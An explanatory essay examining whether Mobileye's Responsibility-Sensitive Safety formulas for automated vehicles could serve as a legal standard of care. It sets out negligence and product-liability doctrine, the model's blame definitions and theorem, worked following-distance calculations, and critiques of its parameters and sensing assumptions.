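# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as a legal standard of fault for automated vehicles

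## How the law finds fault in a crash, and what changes when software drives

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of safe distances and required reactions, meant for deciding which road user is responsible for a crash. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, published it in 2017. They proposed it as both an engineering rule and a standard of fault for automated vehicles, whose software does all the driving for at least part of a trip. Courts already have a standard of fault for human drivers, which judges developed over more than a century of collision cases.

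An ordinary crash shows how that standard works. A driver on a city street moves left into a gap in front of another car, which runs into the back of hers. The other driver injures his neck and sues her. He says she cut in, while she says he was too close and wasn't looking.

### What the injured driver must prove

His claim is for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's version of the test, which the UBC Wiki reproduces, he must show that the merging driver owed him a duty of care, that her behaviour breached the standard of care, that he suffered damage, and that her breach caused the damage in fact and in law. American and English courts use much the same test. His claim can fail on causation even if she drove badly. If he was reading his phone and would have hit any car ahead of him, her lane change may have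 made no difference.

The duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care toward people one's conduct could harm. A teaching outline from Lewis & Clark Law School, *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, treats whether a duty exists as a yes-or-no question, and the answer is yes unless a special rule excludes it. Drivers owe a duty to the people around them, so neither side in this lawsuit will dispute it. They will dispute the standard of care, which is how much care the duty demands in the circumstances. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025), a paper on coding British traffic rules for automated vehicles, starts from an English definition of 1856: a person is negligent who does what a prudent and reasonable person would not do, or fails to do what a reasonable person would do. The reasonable person is imaginary, and the standard makes no allowance for inexperience.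 In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner on her third lesson to the standard of a competent driver.

### How a court decides what was reasonable

Traffic rules are the obvious place to start when deciding fault. In most American states, a driver who breaks a safety statute without an excuse, and so causes the kind of accident the statute aims to prevent, is negligent for that reason alone, a doctrine called negligence per se. British practice is looser. The Highway Code's MUST rules rest on criminal law, as Sartor and colleagues explain, while most of the others describe how a good driver behaves. Ignoring a "should" rule is not in itself an offence, though a court may count it against the driver. Obeying the rules helps a driver's case, but someone who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be negligent.

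Traffic rules often leave open what counts as reasonable driving. California's vehicle code forbids drivers to leave their lane until they can do so "with reasonable safety", or to follow another car more closely than is "reasonable and prudent". Each driver in this crash can accuse the other of breaking the code, and a jury must decide what was reasonable before it can tell who did.

Custom carries similar weight. If most drivers in heavy traffic merge into gaps as small as the one she chose, she can offer that practice as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still find the practice careless. In the leading American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy because "a whole calling may have unduly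 lagged" in adopting new devices.

Fault also depends on foreseeability, meaning what a careful driver would have expected. A reasonable driver does not assume that everyone else will behave well. She checks for a car coming up fast in the next lane and eases off when she sees an indicator flashing ahead. She does not have to guard against something no one would anticipate, such as a car without lights at twice the speed limit.

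All of this rests on weighing precautions against risk. Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, a preliminary working paper on accident law and automated vehicles, explains in economic terms that the law requires an extra precaution when its expected benefit, in fewer or milder accidents, is greater than its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting for the next gap would have cut the chance of a crash from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and that an average crash does $50,000 of harm. Waiting would have avoided $4.50 of expected harm and taken her a few seconds, so a reasonable driver waits. Giving up the lane change altogether would have avoided the remaining 50 cents of expected harm but required a long detour, so the law does not require it. In practice, juries rarely do this calculation, and nobody at the scene knows the probabilities.

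The following driver's own conduct matters too. In many American states, the fact that he hit her from behind raises a presumption that he was the negligent one, which he can rebut with evidence that she cut in. If the jury finds both at fault, the result depends on the state. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, any fault on his part defeats his claim. Most states have moved to comparative fault, under which the jury divides responsibility by percentage and reduces his damages by his share. The majority use a modified form that also cuts him off entirely at about half the blame. On a claim for $100,000, with the example states from Talley:

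| Rule | Example states | He is 40% at fault | He is 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | Alabama, Maryland, Virginia | $0 | $0 |
| Pure comparative fault | California, New York | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Modified comparative fault | Illinois, Massachusetts, Texas | $60,000 | $0 |

### Software takes the wheel

If software makes the lane change and no human is expected to supervise it, the injured man has no driver to sue. Engineers call this kind of automation Level 4 if it works only under set conditions and Level 5 if it works everywhere.

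*Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2019) describes a crash in San Francisco in December 2017. A car from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, was travelling at twelve miles an hour in the centre lane when it began to move left into a gap. A motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, rode up into the space it was leaving. A minivan ahead slowed and closed the gap, and the car moved back into its lane and knocked Nilsson over. The police blamed Nilsson, under a California rule that allows passing on the right only in conditions "permitting that movement in safety". He sued General Motors, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. The two sides soon settled, so no court ruled on whether software can drive negligently in the way a person can.

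Nilsson could have sued other parties. Soh (2021) argues in *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles* that liability has always followed control, and that control in law means influence over a risk. An employer controls an employee in this sense without dictating every movement. By that reasoning, several parties share control of an automated car. The manufacturer designs and tests it, a software supplier may have written the code that chooses a gap in traffic, and a fleet operator decides where and when the car runs. An owner may be liable for skipping an update or neglecting the brakes.

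Negligence remains available against any of them, but people disagree about what should count as careless. Talley thinks it makes almost no sense to ask whether an algorithm took due care in the moment, because people made the relevant choices months earlier, at the design stage. Casey would judge how the car behaved on the road rather than examine its code. Courts already judge human drivers using traffic codes and rules of thumb, without understanding how the brain steers a car. Where direct proof is missing, the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a jury infer fault from the circumstances, as when a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse onto a passer-by. In 2013 a federal judge in California let a claim over a Toyota's sudden acceleration go forward even though the plaintiff could not identify the precise software defect.

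Automated cars also keep detailed records of what their sensors detect. Casey counts 86 collisions in California between 2014 and September 2018 in which the car was driving itself, and finds that none went to trial and that the automated system was at fault in two. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the manufacturers file the reports and many of the collisions were simple cases in which a human ran into a car that was stopped or creeping forward. Fault is harder to decide in a lane change, where the two sides may agree that the log shows a gap of eleven metres and the exact speed of both cars, but still disagree about whether the gap was large enough.

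### Defective design

Most commentators expect such claims to become claims of product liability, the liability of a maker or seller for harm caused by a defective product. Product liability grew out of contract law, under which a buyer could usually sue only the dealer who sold him the goods. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held a manufacturer liable to a man who had no contract with it, after a wheel collapsed on his new car. Later courts extended protection to bystanders.

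American law distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. A badly wired sensor is a manufacturing defect, and the maker is liable however careful it was. If the injured man claims instead that the software worked as its engineers intended but the gap they chose was too small, he is alleging a design defect. Under the American Law Institute's *Third Restatement*, an influential summary of the law, he must then show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risk. His expert might propose software that waits for a gap half a second longer. The company might reply that such a car would sit in traffic with its indicator on and cause other crashes. The jury then compares costs and benefits, much as it would in judging a human driver, which is why Casey calls "strict" product liability a misnomer for design defects. Some states instead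 apply a test based on what an ordinary consumer would expect of the product, though courts tend to avoid it for complicated machinery.

Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, doubt that the alternative-design test can survive. Software improves constantly, so a better version will nearly always exist by the time of trial. If most cars run similar software, there will be little to compare any one design with, and systems that keep learning have no fixed design to examine. The objection is strongest when a car fails to detect something, as in their example of a vehicle that could not be distinguished from the sun and sky. It is weaker for a lane change, where an expert can describe the alternative as a longer gap without examining the code.

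Mark Geistfeld of New York University has suggested protecting a manufacturer from design-defect claims if test data show that its cars are at least twice as safe as conventional ones and it warns buyers of the remaining risk. Abraham and Rabin answer that a chainsaw's guard can be defective even if it is twice as safe as no guard.

### Paying without finding fault

A legislature could make the company strictly liable, so that it would pay for any crash its car caused, however carefully it had designed the car. Many civil-law countries, including France and Germany, already presume drivers liable in roughly this way, but allow defences such as the victim's own negligence. No-fault compensation goes further. Soh explains that a strict-liability claimant must still prove that the defendant caused the accident, while in a pure no-fault system, such as New Zealand's, the injury itself can be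 enough.

Abraham and Rabin propose a scheme of this sort for the United States, called Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility and modelled on workers' compensation. Makers of Level 4 and 5 vehicles would pay into a national fund, at first by market share and later according to the injuries their own cars caused. The fund would compensate bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of such a vehicle, and victims would lose the right to sue over defects. Their summary, *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Bloomberg Law, 2018), proposes covering unlimited medical costs, up to $1 million in lost wages, and up to $500,000 for permanent or long-term injuries. The scheme would start once about a quarter of registered vehicles were highly automated, which is far above the current American share.

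For collisions between conventional and automated cars, Abraham and Rabin want to replace the injured man's lawsuit with either a claim on the fund or compulsory insurance of his own. He would benefit because he would not have to prove that the lane change was careless. Casey objects that manufacturers would then pay for the mistakes of human drivers. Fault would also still matter in some cases. Abraham and Rabin would refuse compensation to a cyclist who rides into the back of an automated car that was "properly" coming to a stop, so someone would have to decide what counts as stopping properly.

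### Keeping negligence

Talley defends fault on the ground that it gives both sides a reason to be careful. In his model an injurer and a victim each choose how much care to take, and the total cost to society is

p(xᵢ, xᵥ)·H + wᵢxᵢ + wᵥxᵥ

where xᵢ and xᵥ are the care taken by injurer and victim, wᵢ and wᵥ are what each unit of care costs them, p is the probability of a crash and H is the harm it does. The best outcome is the pair of care levels that makes this sum smallest. If injurers never pay, they take no care. If they always pay in full, victims take none, because someone else covers their losses. A negligence rule avoids both failures, provided that the court sets the standard at the best level of care. The injurer takes exactly that much, since he then owes nothing, and the victim, who now bears any remaining loss, has every reason to be careful too.

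When software drives, the model assumes that its designers pay in advance to prepare it for a range of situations. The software then avoids every accident within that range and behaves erratically outside it. This assumption fits poorly with modern systems, which learn from data and cope, more or less well, with situations nobody listed, but the main result does not obviously depend on it. In Talley's analysis, holding manufacturers to either ordinary negligence or strict liability with a defence based on the victim's fault gives good incentives, as long as human drivers must still take due care. Strict liability leaves the cost of unavoidable crashes with the automated side, which would discourage people from switching to automated cars. A few states, including Pennsylvania and Oklahoma, reject the victim-fault defence in product cases, so people there would have less reason to be careful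 around such cars.

*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2020) considers a future without human drivers. In his model, making manufacturers strictly liable to victims would leave accident risks about where they would be with no liability at all. Shavell proposes that damages be paid to the state instead of to victims.

The case for negligence depends on the optimistic assumption that a court can find the right level of care and check whether each side met it. In the lane change, the court would have to know how large a gap was large enough, and so far juries decide that afterwards, by what they think is reasonable. According to Abraham and Rabin, car makers dislike the unpredictability of product liability, and its variation from state to state, as much as the sums at stake.

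In 2017 Mobileye proposed writing the standard of care as formulas, so that anyone who knew the speeds and distances could calculate whether a lane change was acceptable. A manufacturer has reason to want this, because its engineers must choose the smallest acceptable gap in advance for every car in the fleet, and under the present rules they find out whether the choice was reasonable only after a crash.

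## Mobileye's case for defining blame by formula

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) begins by defining an action as absolutely safe if no accident can ever follow it. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with traffic on every side, has no such action available, because any of the vehicles around it could swerve into it and it would have nowhere to go. The only way to avoid such positions is to leave the car parked. A manufacturer therefore cannot promise that its car will never be in a crash. It might promise that the car will never cause one, but that promise requires a definition of causing a crash.

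The usual alternative to a formula is to show statistically that the car crashes less often than human drivers do. American drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. Mobileye assumes that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times better, which means a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, equate this to a thousand people driving day and night for 114 years. Even then the evidence would be weak, since a car that kills someone once in a billion hours has at least a 13% chance of driving that long without a death. Any change to the planning software would also mean starting again. Much of this difficulty depends on the thousandfold target, though. By the same arithmetic, showing that a car matches human drivers would take 30 million miles,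 which a large fleet can drive.

Automated cars also suit a definition of fault that is fixed in advance. Shashua (2017) points out in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* that with human drivers, people work out blame after a crash from imperfect information. An automated car measures the traffic around it accurately, has a known reaction time and braking power, and never gets distracted, so engineers can program it to follow a rule. Solomon reports in *Mobileye's CEO sets out formula for safe and cheap self-driving cars* that Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argued in a plain-language summary that investigations could then be "short and based on facts".

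The definition of blame had to match human judgement, and engineers had to be able to prove that a car obeyed it. It also had to let the car drive assertively enough to keep traffic moving. A rule that a merging car must never make anyone else slow down, for example, would be very safe, but a car that followed it would never merge in heavy traffic.

### Five rules

Drivers already follow a good many unwritten rules. Intel (2019), which had bought Mobileye two years earlier, called them a social contract and complained that it had no specific definition of what is safe. RSS starts from five of them:

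1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not move recklessly into another car's path.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where visibility is poor.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

The third rule means that a green light does not entitle a car to drive into someone who is stuck in the junction.

### Blame in the August 2017 version

In the first version of the paper, blame for a crash depends on a single earlier moment, the blame time (Definition 5). Each car has a corridor, which is a strip of road as wide as the car, extending ahead of and behind it. Another car cuts in when it first enters that corridor. The distance between two cars is safe if the rear car could stop in time after the front car suddenly braked hard. The blame time is the earliest moment before the crash when one car was in the other's corridor and the distance between them was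 unsafe.

Who is to blame then depends on how the danger began (Definition 8). If the cars were already in line and the gap shrank until it was unsafe, the rear car is to blame. If the danger began with a cut-in, both cars are to blame, unless one was clearly nearer the centre of the lane and was not moving sideways appreciably faster than the other, in which case only the other car is to blame. This exception clears a driver who stayed in her lane. When two cars move into an empty middle lane from opposite sides and collide, they usually share the blame.

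Under Definition 10, if the parties could not see each other at first, and only one of them was travelling faster than a set limit once they could, that one alone is to blame. Under Definition 11, in a crash with a pedestrian, the car is to blame unless it had stopped completely, the pedestrian ran into its side while it was barely moving sideways, or the pedestrian was moving faster than a set limit. This is close to strict liability, because a car that hits someone who steps out against a red light is to blame even if it had no time to stop.

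### What Theorem 1 proves

Mobileye then shows that a car can avoid blame under these definitions. The car's emergency manoeuvre is to brake as hard as possible and straighten up in its lane. A state is safe if the car could begin this manoeuvre from it without having an accident for which it was to blame. A command is cautious if it leads to another safe state, whatever the other vehicles do within an agreed range of behaviour. According to Theorem 1, a car that starts in a safe state and follows only cautious commands, or performs the emergency manoeuvre when no cautious command is available, will never make accidents "of its blame".

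The proof is by induction. If the car is safe now and its next command is cautious, it will be safe at the next step, and so on for the whole trip. The software therefore has to check only one step ahead, instead of searching every possible future for what Mobileye calls a "butterfly effect", in which a harmless-looking move leads to a crash much later.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" (2017) also argues that a utopia without accidents is possible. In its model, at least one party is to blame for every accident, so there would be no accidents if all road users avoided blame.

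The theorem does not guarantee that the car will avoid collisions on real roads, because other drivers can still hit it. The proof also assumes that the car perceives its surroundings correctly and that other vehicles stay within the agreed range of behaviour. Most importantly, the theorem concerns blame only as Definition 8 assigns it. The proof cannot show that this definition is fair, because a definition that never blamed automated cars would make the theorem trivially true.

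Mobileye's public statements have often dropped these conditions. In October 2017 Intel announced a formula to ensure that a car "does not cause accidents for which it can be blamed", which is roughly what the theorem shows. The same press release described a "Safe State" in which the car cannot be the cause of an accident, whatever other vehicles do. *The Responsibility Sensitive Safety (RSS) Formal Model toward Safety Guarantees*, the abstract of a 2018 keynote by Shashua, kept the narrower claim that the car will never cause an accident "due to Planning". But in May 2018 The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* reported his core argument as "this car will never cause an accident". Its reporter objected that, by this reasoning, automated cars could have more accidents than human drivers and still pass if their owners' definition of "cause" cleared them. Mobileye's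 *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) repeated the broader claim, expressing the belief that any car that follows the five rules will never cause an accident.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction for logicians, describes the model more cautiously. It calls it unrealistic to expect a world without accidents and treats the rules as "contracts" that mark where one party's responsibility ends. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) now ask for a failure record at least as good as human drivers' and the elimination of "unreasonable" risk. This brings back the statistical test they had once dismissed, with a much easier target.

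### From blame to an interpretation of the duty of care

Mobileye later rewrote the model. The first version of its paper presented RSS as a formal account of who is to blame for an accident, while the final version, dated October 2018, presents it as "an interpretation" of the duty of care in tort law. Mobileye reasons that nobody could drive while guarding against everything other people might do, so a careful driver makes reasonable assumptions about how badly others will behave. RSS writes those assumptions down as numbers. Lawyers would call this the standard of care rather than the duty itself. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still introduces RSS through the duty of care.

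Calling RSS an interpretation is more modest, because it allows for others. The definition of responsibility changed too. A situation is now dangerous when two cars are too close both along the road and sideways, and the moment this begins is mostly called the danger threshold time. From then on, each car owes a proper response. If the cars were already in the same lane, the front car may brake no harder than a set limit, and the rear car must brake at a set rate or harder after its response time. If they were side by side, or nearly so, a car moving sideways towards the other must stop doing so. A car that fails to make its proper response is responsible for any crash that follows, and both cars can be responsible.

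The final version is less favourable to pedestrians. It gives them priority on a typical residential street, but gives cars priority on a road with a pavement where pedestrians would not be expected to run out. If someone steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible, although it would have been under the 2017 rule.

The final version of the paper also allows for crashes in which nobody is clearly responsible. In one example, a car is following another at a safe distance on a motorway when the leading car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle that it had been hiding from view. The following car has no room to swerve and hits the stationary vehicle. It is not responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the leading car was keeping a proper distance from whatever lay ahead. The leading car behaved badly but was not in the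 collision, and the paper says it is unclear whether anyone can blame it. The paper still proves that no collisions would occur if everyone complied, since the leading car would then have braked earlier. This proof preserves the utopia argument but does not help an insurer decide who pays for this crash.

### A worked case

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the final version gives the minimum safe gap as

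d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v_f² / 2b₂

where vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b₁ is the least it must brake afterwards, and b₂ is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

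Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, or 90 km/h. One cuts in 60 metres ahead of the other and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car holds its speed for one second and then brakes at 4 m/s². The rear car needs 103 metres to stop but has only 99, the 60-metre gap plus the 39 metres the front car takes to stop, so it hits the stationary car at about 20 km/h.

Take a response time of 1 second, a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and maximum front braking of 8 m/s². Responsibility then depends on how hard the rules require the rear car to brake:

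| Required rear braking | Safe gap | Cut-in at 60 m | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 25 + 1.5 + 98 − 39.1 ≈ 85 m | Unsafe | The car that cut in |
| 6 m/s² | 25 + 1.5 + 65.3 − 39.1 ≈ 53 m | Safe | The rear car |

With the higher figure, the gap is safe when the front car cuts in but becomes unsafe about 0.3 seconds later because the front car is slowing down. The rear car then has a second to respond, after which it must brake at 6 m/s² or more. It brakes at only 4 m/s², so it is responsible. The crash is the same in both rows, but who is responsible depends on one parameter, which Mobileye wants regulators to set.

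The table applies only the basic proper response. The final version also turns the fifth rule into a duty to evade (Definition 13), which may put some responsibility back on the rear car in the first row, because that car would have stopped in time if it had braked at 4.3 m/s² instead of 4.

The parameters also determine how cautiously the car drives. If it had to allow for a front car that could stop instantly, the last term would drop to zero and the safe gap in the first row would grow to about 124 metres. Mobileye accepts that normal traffic could not flow under such assumptions, so it uses reasonable ones instead.

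### When two cars date the danger differently

The calculation treats the start of the danger as a single moment. Roohi and colleagues found a problem with this in June 2018, when they rewrote the rules for a straight road in precise logical terms as a challenge for verification software. As they read the model, it gives a car time to respond to danger but assumes that it observes the other car's speed and position instantly. When they let each car's information lag by up to the response time, the same crash could have different blame times for the two cars, and it was no longer obvious that every crash would have one. In the second row of the table, a rear car working from data 0.2 seconds old would recognise the danger 0.2 seconds late, and the braking deadline calculated from its log would be later.

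Roohi and colleagues also argue informally that cars keeping the minimum gap based on delayed information can collide even if they all follow the rules. A car that follows the rules still cannot be responsible, but only because the model defines responsibility that way. The utopia argument depends on every accident having at least one responsible party, and they leave open whether that is true. Engineers could presumably build the delay into the response time, though Roohi and colleagues insist that any repair would need its own proof. An error of a fifth of a second matters little in most crashes, but people would most want a formula for the close cases.

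### The check against 37 crash scenarios

Shashua has challenged his critics to find an accident in which RSS and common sense disagree about blame. In November 2017 he wrote that Mobileye had found none, even after reviewing a study by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The study sorts 6 million crashes into 37 scenarios that cover 99.4% of them, and he said that "they all fit". He told an interviewer much the same the following year (Hammerschmidt, *We need standardized criteria for autonomous driving*).

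Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* leaves out vehicle failures, loss of control and collisions with stationary objects, because RSS deals only with encounters between road users. It also works from diagrams of each type of crash. For example, it treats four kinds of rear-end collision as one and blames the rear car in all of them. The paper's main weakness is that the authors set out to show that the model assigns blame as a human would, but compared its results with their own view of common sense and not with verdicts, insurers' decisions or the opinions of other drivers.

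Mobileye found one awkward case, in which a car without priority edges into a junction while a car with priority is still far enough away to stop. If they collide, the car with priority can bear all the blame under RSS. Mobileye concedes that people would often blame the other driver as well, but replies that the model will never clear an automated car that people would blame. That is true if the automated car has priority, but if it is the one edging out, the same rule clears it and puts all the blame on the human driver.

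### Shashua's answer on immunity

In his November 2017 article, Shashua said that critics who saw RSS as a way for manufacturers to escape liability had misunderstood it, because human judgement "includes avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame". Under RSS, an automated car with a green light is still at fault if it drives into a vehicle that is blocking the junction. It may break a traffic rule to escape a collision, for example by crossing a solid line, provided that it does not cause another collision. It may not choose a lesser collision over a worse one, because the car that looks safer to hit might have a baby in the back seat.

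This answers the charge that RSS would make cars indifferent to accidents they could avoid, but it does not settle the manufacturer's liability after an accident. In May 2018 Shashua told reporters that technology suppliers and car makers would be liable, not passengers, according to Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018). He also said that a company would only have to show that its car had made no sensing mistake for the blame to fall on the other driver. If courts accepted that, a manufacturer whose car followed the formulas would have a complete defence to any claim about its driving decisions. A manufacturer would have little defence if the log showed that its car had braked at 4 m/s² when the formulas required 6.

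## Can a formula stand for reasonable care?

A manufacturer could use RSS as a complete defence only if courts accepted that a car following the formulas had driven with reasonable care. Legal scholars have said little about whether courts should accept this, and few lawyers seem to have discussed RSS by name, despite plenty of engineering work on it. The clearest exception is Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, who commented on it to a journalist in 2018. Anyone assessing RSS as law therefore has to borrow arguments from the many legal writings on automated vehicles in general.

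### Fixing the standard in advance

*Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) divides traffic law into rules for manufacturers and rules for drivers. The rules for manufacturers, such as those on brakes, are precise enough for an engineer to follow without interpreting them. Drivers must show "reasonable care and attention", a vague phrase that lets courts deal with situations nobody foresaw and balance competing values. The paper is about automated vehicles in general, but on its account RSS would replace a vague rule for drivers with a precise one for manufacturers, and a jury could no longer consider some things it considers now.

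The RSS safe distance depends only on speeds and the chosen parameters, so a flashing indicator does not change it. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, the computer scientist Ichiro Hasuo lists awareness of turn signals among the improvements still to be made, and says that other drivers' responsibilities will be "totally different" depending on whether a signal is blinking.

Reasonable care is harder to capture in a formula when there is an emergency. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), an engineering paper, warns that RSS can assign responsibility badly when a car departs from its proper response and other road users benefit. Suppose a child runs into the road and a car can miss her only by scraping an empty parked van. A jury would be unlikely to call that careless, but RSS forbids a car to escape one collision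 by causing another. Shashua said in 2017 that Mobileye could add an exception called "blame transitivity", which would make whoever started the chain of events responsible for all of it, but he chose to leave it out.

Mobileye's best reply, made on its website, is that people judge a driving decision after the accident, when they already know what happened next. Sensible people can disagree about whether a car at a junction should have yielded or gone ahead, but the engineers had to choose in advance. Mobileye also points out that legislators already turn some judgements of this kind into numbers when they set speed limits.

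The comparison with speed limits supports treating a breach of RSS as evidence of fault, but not treating compliance as a complete defence, because courts don't accept obeying the speed limit as conclusive proof of reasonable care. Advance notice of the rules also helps manufacturers much more than human drivers. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* points out that RSS applies its rules to every vehicle. A woman who cuts in front of an automated car could therefore be at fault for leaving less than 85 metres, even if she had never heard of that figure and could not measure the distance from her seat.

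Researchers could test how much this matters by applying the formulas to crashes that courts or insurers have already decided and counting the disagreements. Mobileye's check against 37 crash scenarios did not do this. Researchers could also test rival formulas. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a method that replays a simulated conflict with a model driver in place of the car under test. It uses three model drivers, including RSS, to see whether the attribution of responsibility depends on the choice of model. RSS is only an auxiliary check. The main model brakes by degrees, which the researchers consider closer to real driving than a switch between safe and unsafe.

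In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) use recorded traffic instead of fixed rules to model how drivers share responsibility for avoiding each other in different scenes. They suggest that investigators could use the results to analyse unsafe driving. Such a model might match human behaviour better than RSS does. But it would measure custom, and a court can find a custom careless, as Learned Hand did in the tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper*.

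### Choosing the numbers

The most detailed outside analysis of the following-distance formula comes from Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. It is not fully independent, because Jack Weast worked for Intel, Mobileye's owner, and Intel funded the research. Its results are awkward for Intel all the same. They calculated the safe gap for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of half a second, under different assumptions about braking. Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s²:

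| Least braking by the rear car | Safe gap if the front car can brake at up to 0.3g | Safe gap if the front car can brake at up to 1g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05g (ice) | 621 m | 695 m |
| 0.3g | 26 m | 100 m |
| 0.6g | 2.2 m | 41 m |
| 1g | 1.4 m | 17 m |

If the front car's braking has no upper limit, the largest gap rises to 727 metres. A single cautious value for all conditions is impractical because drivers won't leave half a kilometre between cars on a dry summer day.

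A car also cannot look up the right row. Most cars cannot brake harder than 1g, but some can, and an owner may have fitted better tyres or brakes. The rear car's brakes may be worn, hot or wet from a puddle. On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes, and on a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn. Even two cars on the same stretch of road can have different grip. In one of the paper's examples, the front car brakes in a cleared tyre track through snow, while the car behind is slightly to one side, on ice.

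Koopman and colleagues also found a flaw in the formula itself. It compares where the two cars come to rest, which works if the front car can brake harder than the rear car. Suppose a loaded lorry can brake at only 3 m/s² and the car behind brakes at 8 m/s², with both travelling at 25 m/s. With a response time of one second and acceleration of up to 3 m/s² in that second, the original formula gives a safe gap of zero, because the car needs much less road to stop. But the car would gain 6.6 metres on the lorry before slowing to the same speed. If it started five metres behind, it could hit the lorry while responding exactly as the rules required. Regulators could fix this by assuming strong braking for every vehicle in front, but cars would then have to leave longer gaps behind lorries.

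Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into many small categories, such as a flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and to calculate a safe distance for each. The car's software decides which category applies, partly from prior knowledge. Near freezing point, for instance, it should expect ice on a bridge even if its sensors have found none. This is sensible engineering, and the proof still holds within each category. But in a lawsuit over a crash on that bridge, the formula would give one distance for ice and another for dry road, and the parties would argue about whether the car should have expected ice, which is the same question a jury decides in an ordinary negligence case.

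Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say regulators could set different values for wet roads, ice and snow, and also for human and automated drivers, because machines usually respond faster and can brake more effectively. A driver could then be at fault for cutting in front of a human driver but not for cutting in at the same distance in front of an automated car. In the first row of the earlier worked case, the car that cut in at 60 metres was responsible because the safe gap was 85 metres. If the rear car's required response time were cut from one second to 0.3, a value Hasuo quotes from a study of real driving, the safe gap would be about 52 metres. The cut-in would then be safe, and the rear car would be responsible because it took a full second to brake.

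The values also involve a choice about risk. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street lined with parked cars. The safest car would crawl along in case a child on a fast electric bike shot out, but no human drives that slowly, because society accepts some risk so that people can get around. Mobileye wants regulators to define this "reasonable risk" formally. In 2024 Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also asked the company providing the system to be open about what risk it considers reasonable. Until a regulator acts, the company decides this alone. EE Times reported that early critics of RSS asked how an industry could define safety for its own products.

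Better measurements of braking and response times would narrow the range of plausible values, but regulators would still have to decide how many crashes to accept for smoother traffic. The right values may also change as people adapt. Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, model traffic in general, without reference to RSS, and find that human drivers may take less care once they think the roads have become safer. More people might then cut into a gap that is generous today.

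### Proving that the car saw correctly

Mobileye's theorem covers planning errors, and Intel's *Digitizing the Social Contract* (2019) adds the condition that everything else in the vehicle works properly. The original paper acknowledged that hardware failures, software bugs and sensing mistakes could still cause crashes, and set a target of no more than one such accident in a billion hours. Missy Cummings, then a professor at Duke University, doubted the target for software bugs, citing the car industry's record of software recalls. She told *EE Times* that computer scientists mean something different by "provably safe" than test engineers mean by "safe".

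Shashua's test, as Xconomy reported it, requires a company to show that its car made no sensing mistake, but a log of what the software detected cannot show this. If the software missed a cyclist, the log shows an empty road and every decision looks correct. Investigators would need the raw camera, radar and lidar recordings, or evidence from outside the car, such as a witness or another vehicle's log. The manufacturer holds most of this material and knows best how to interpret it. Even faithfully recorded logs from two cars can differ on when the danger began, as Roohi and colleagues showed.

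Mobileye can fairly answer that sensing errors are easier to judge than driving decisions, because two people looking at the footage will usually agree on whether there was a car in front. They would find it harder to agree on how slippery the road was, which matters just as much to the safe distance. Shashua's rule would make the company prove its case, whereas an injured person suing for negligence normally has to prove fault. If companies had to preserve the raw recordings and share them with the other side, victims might do better than they do now.

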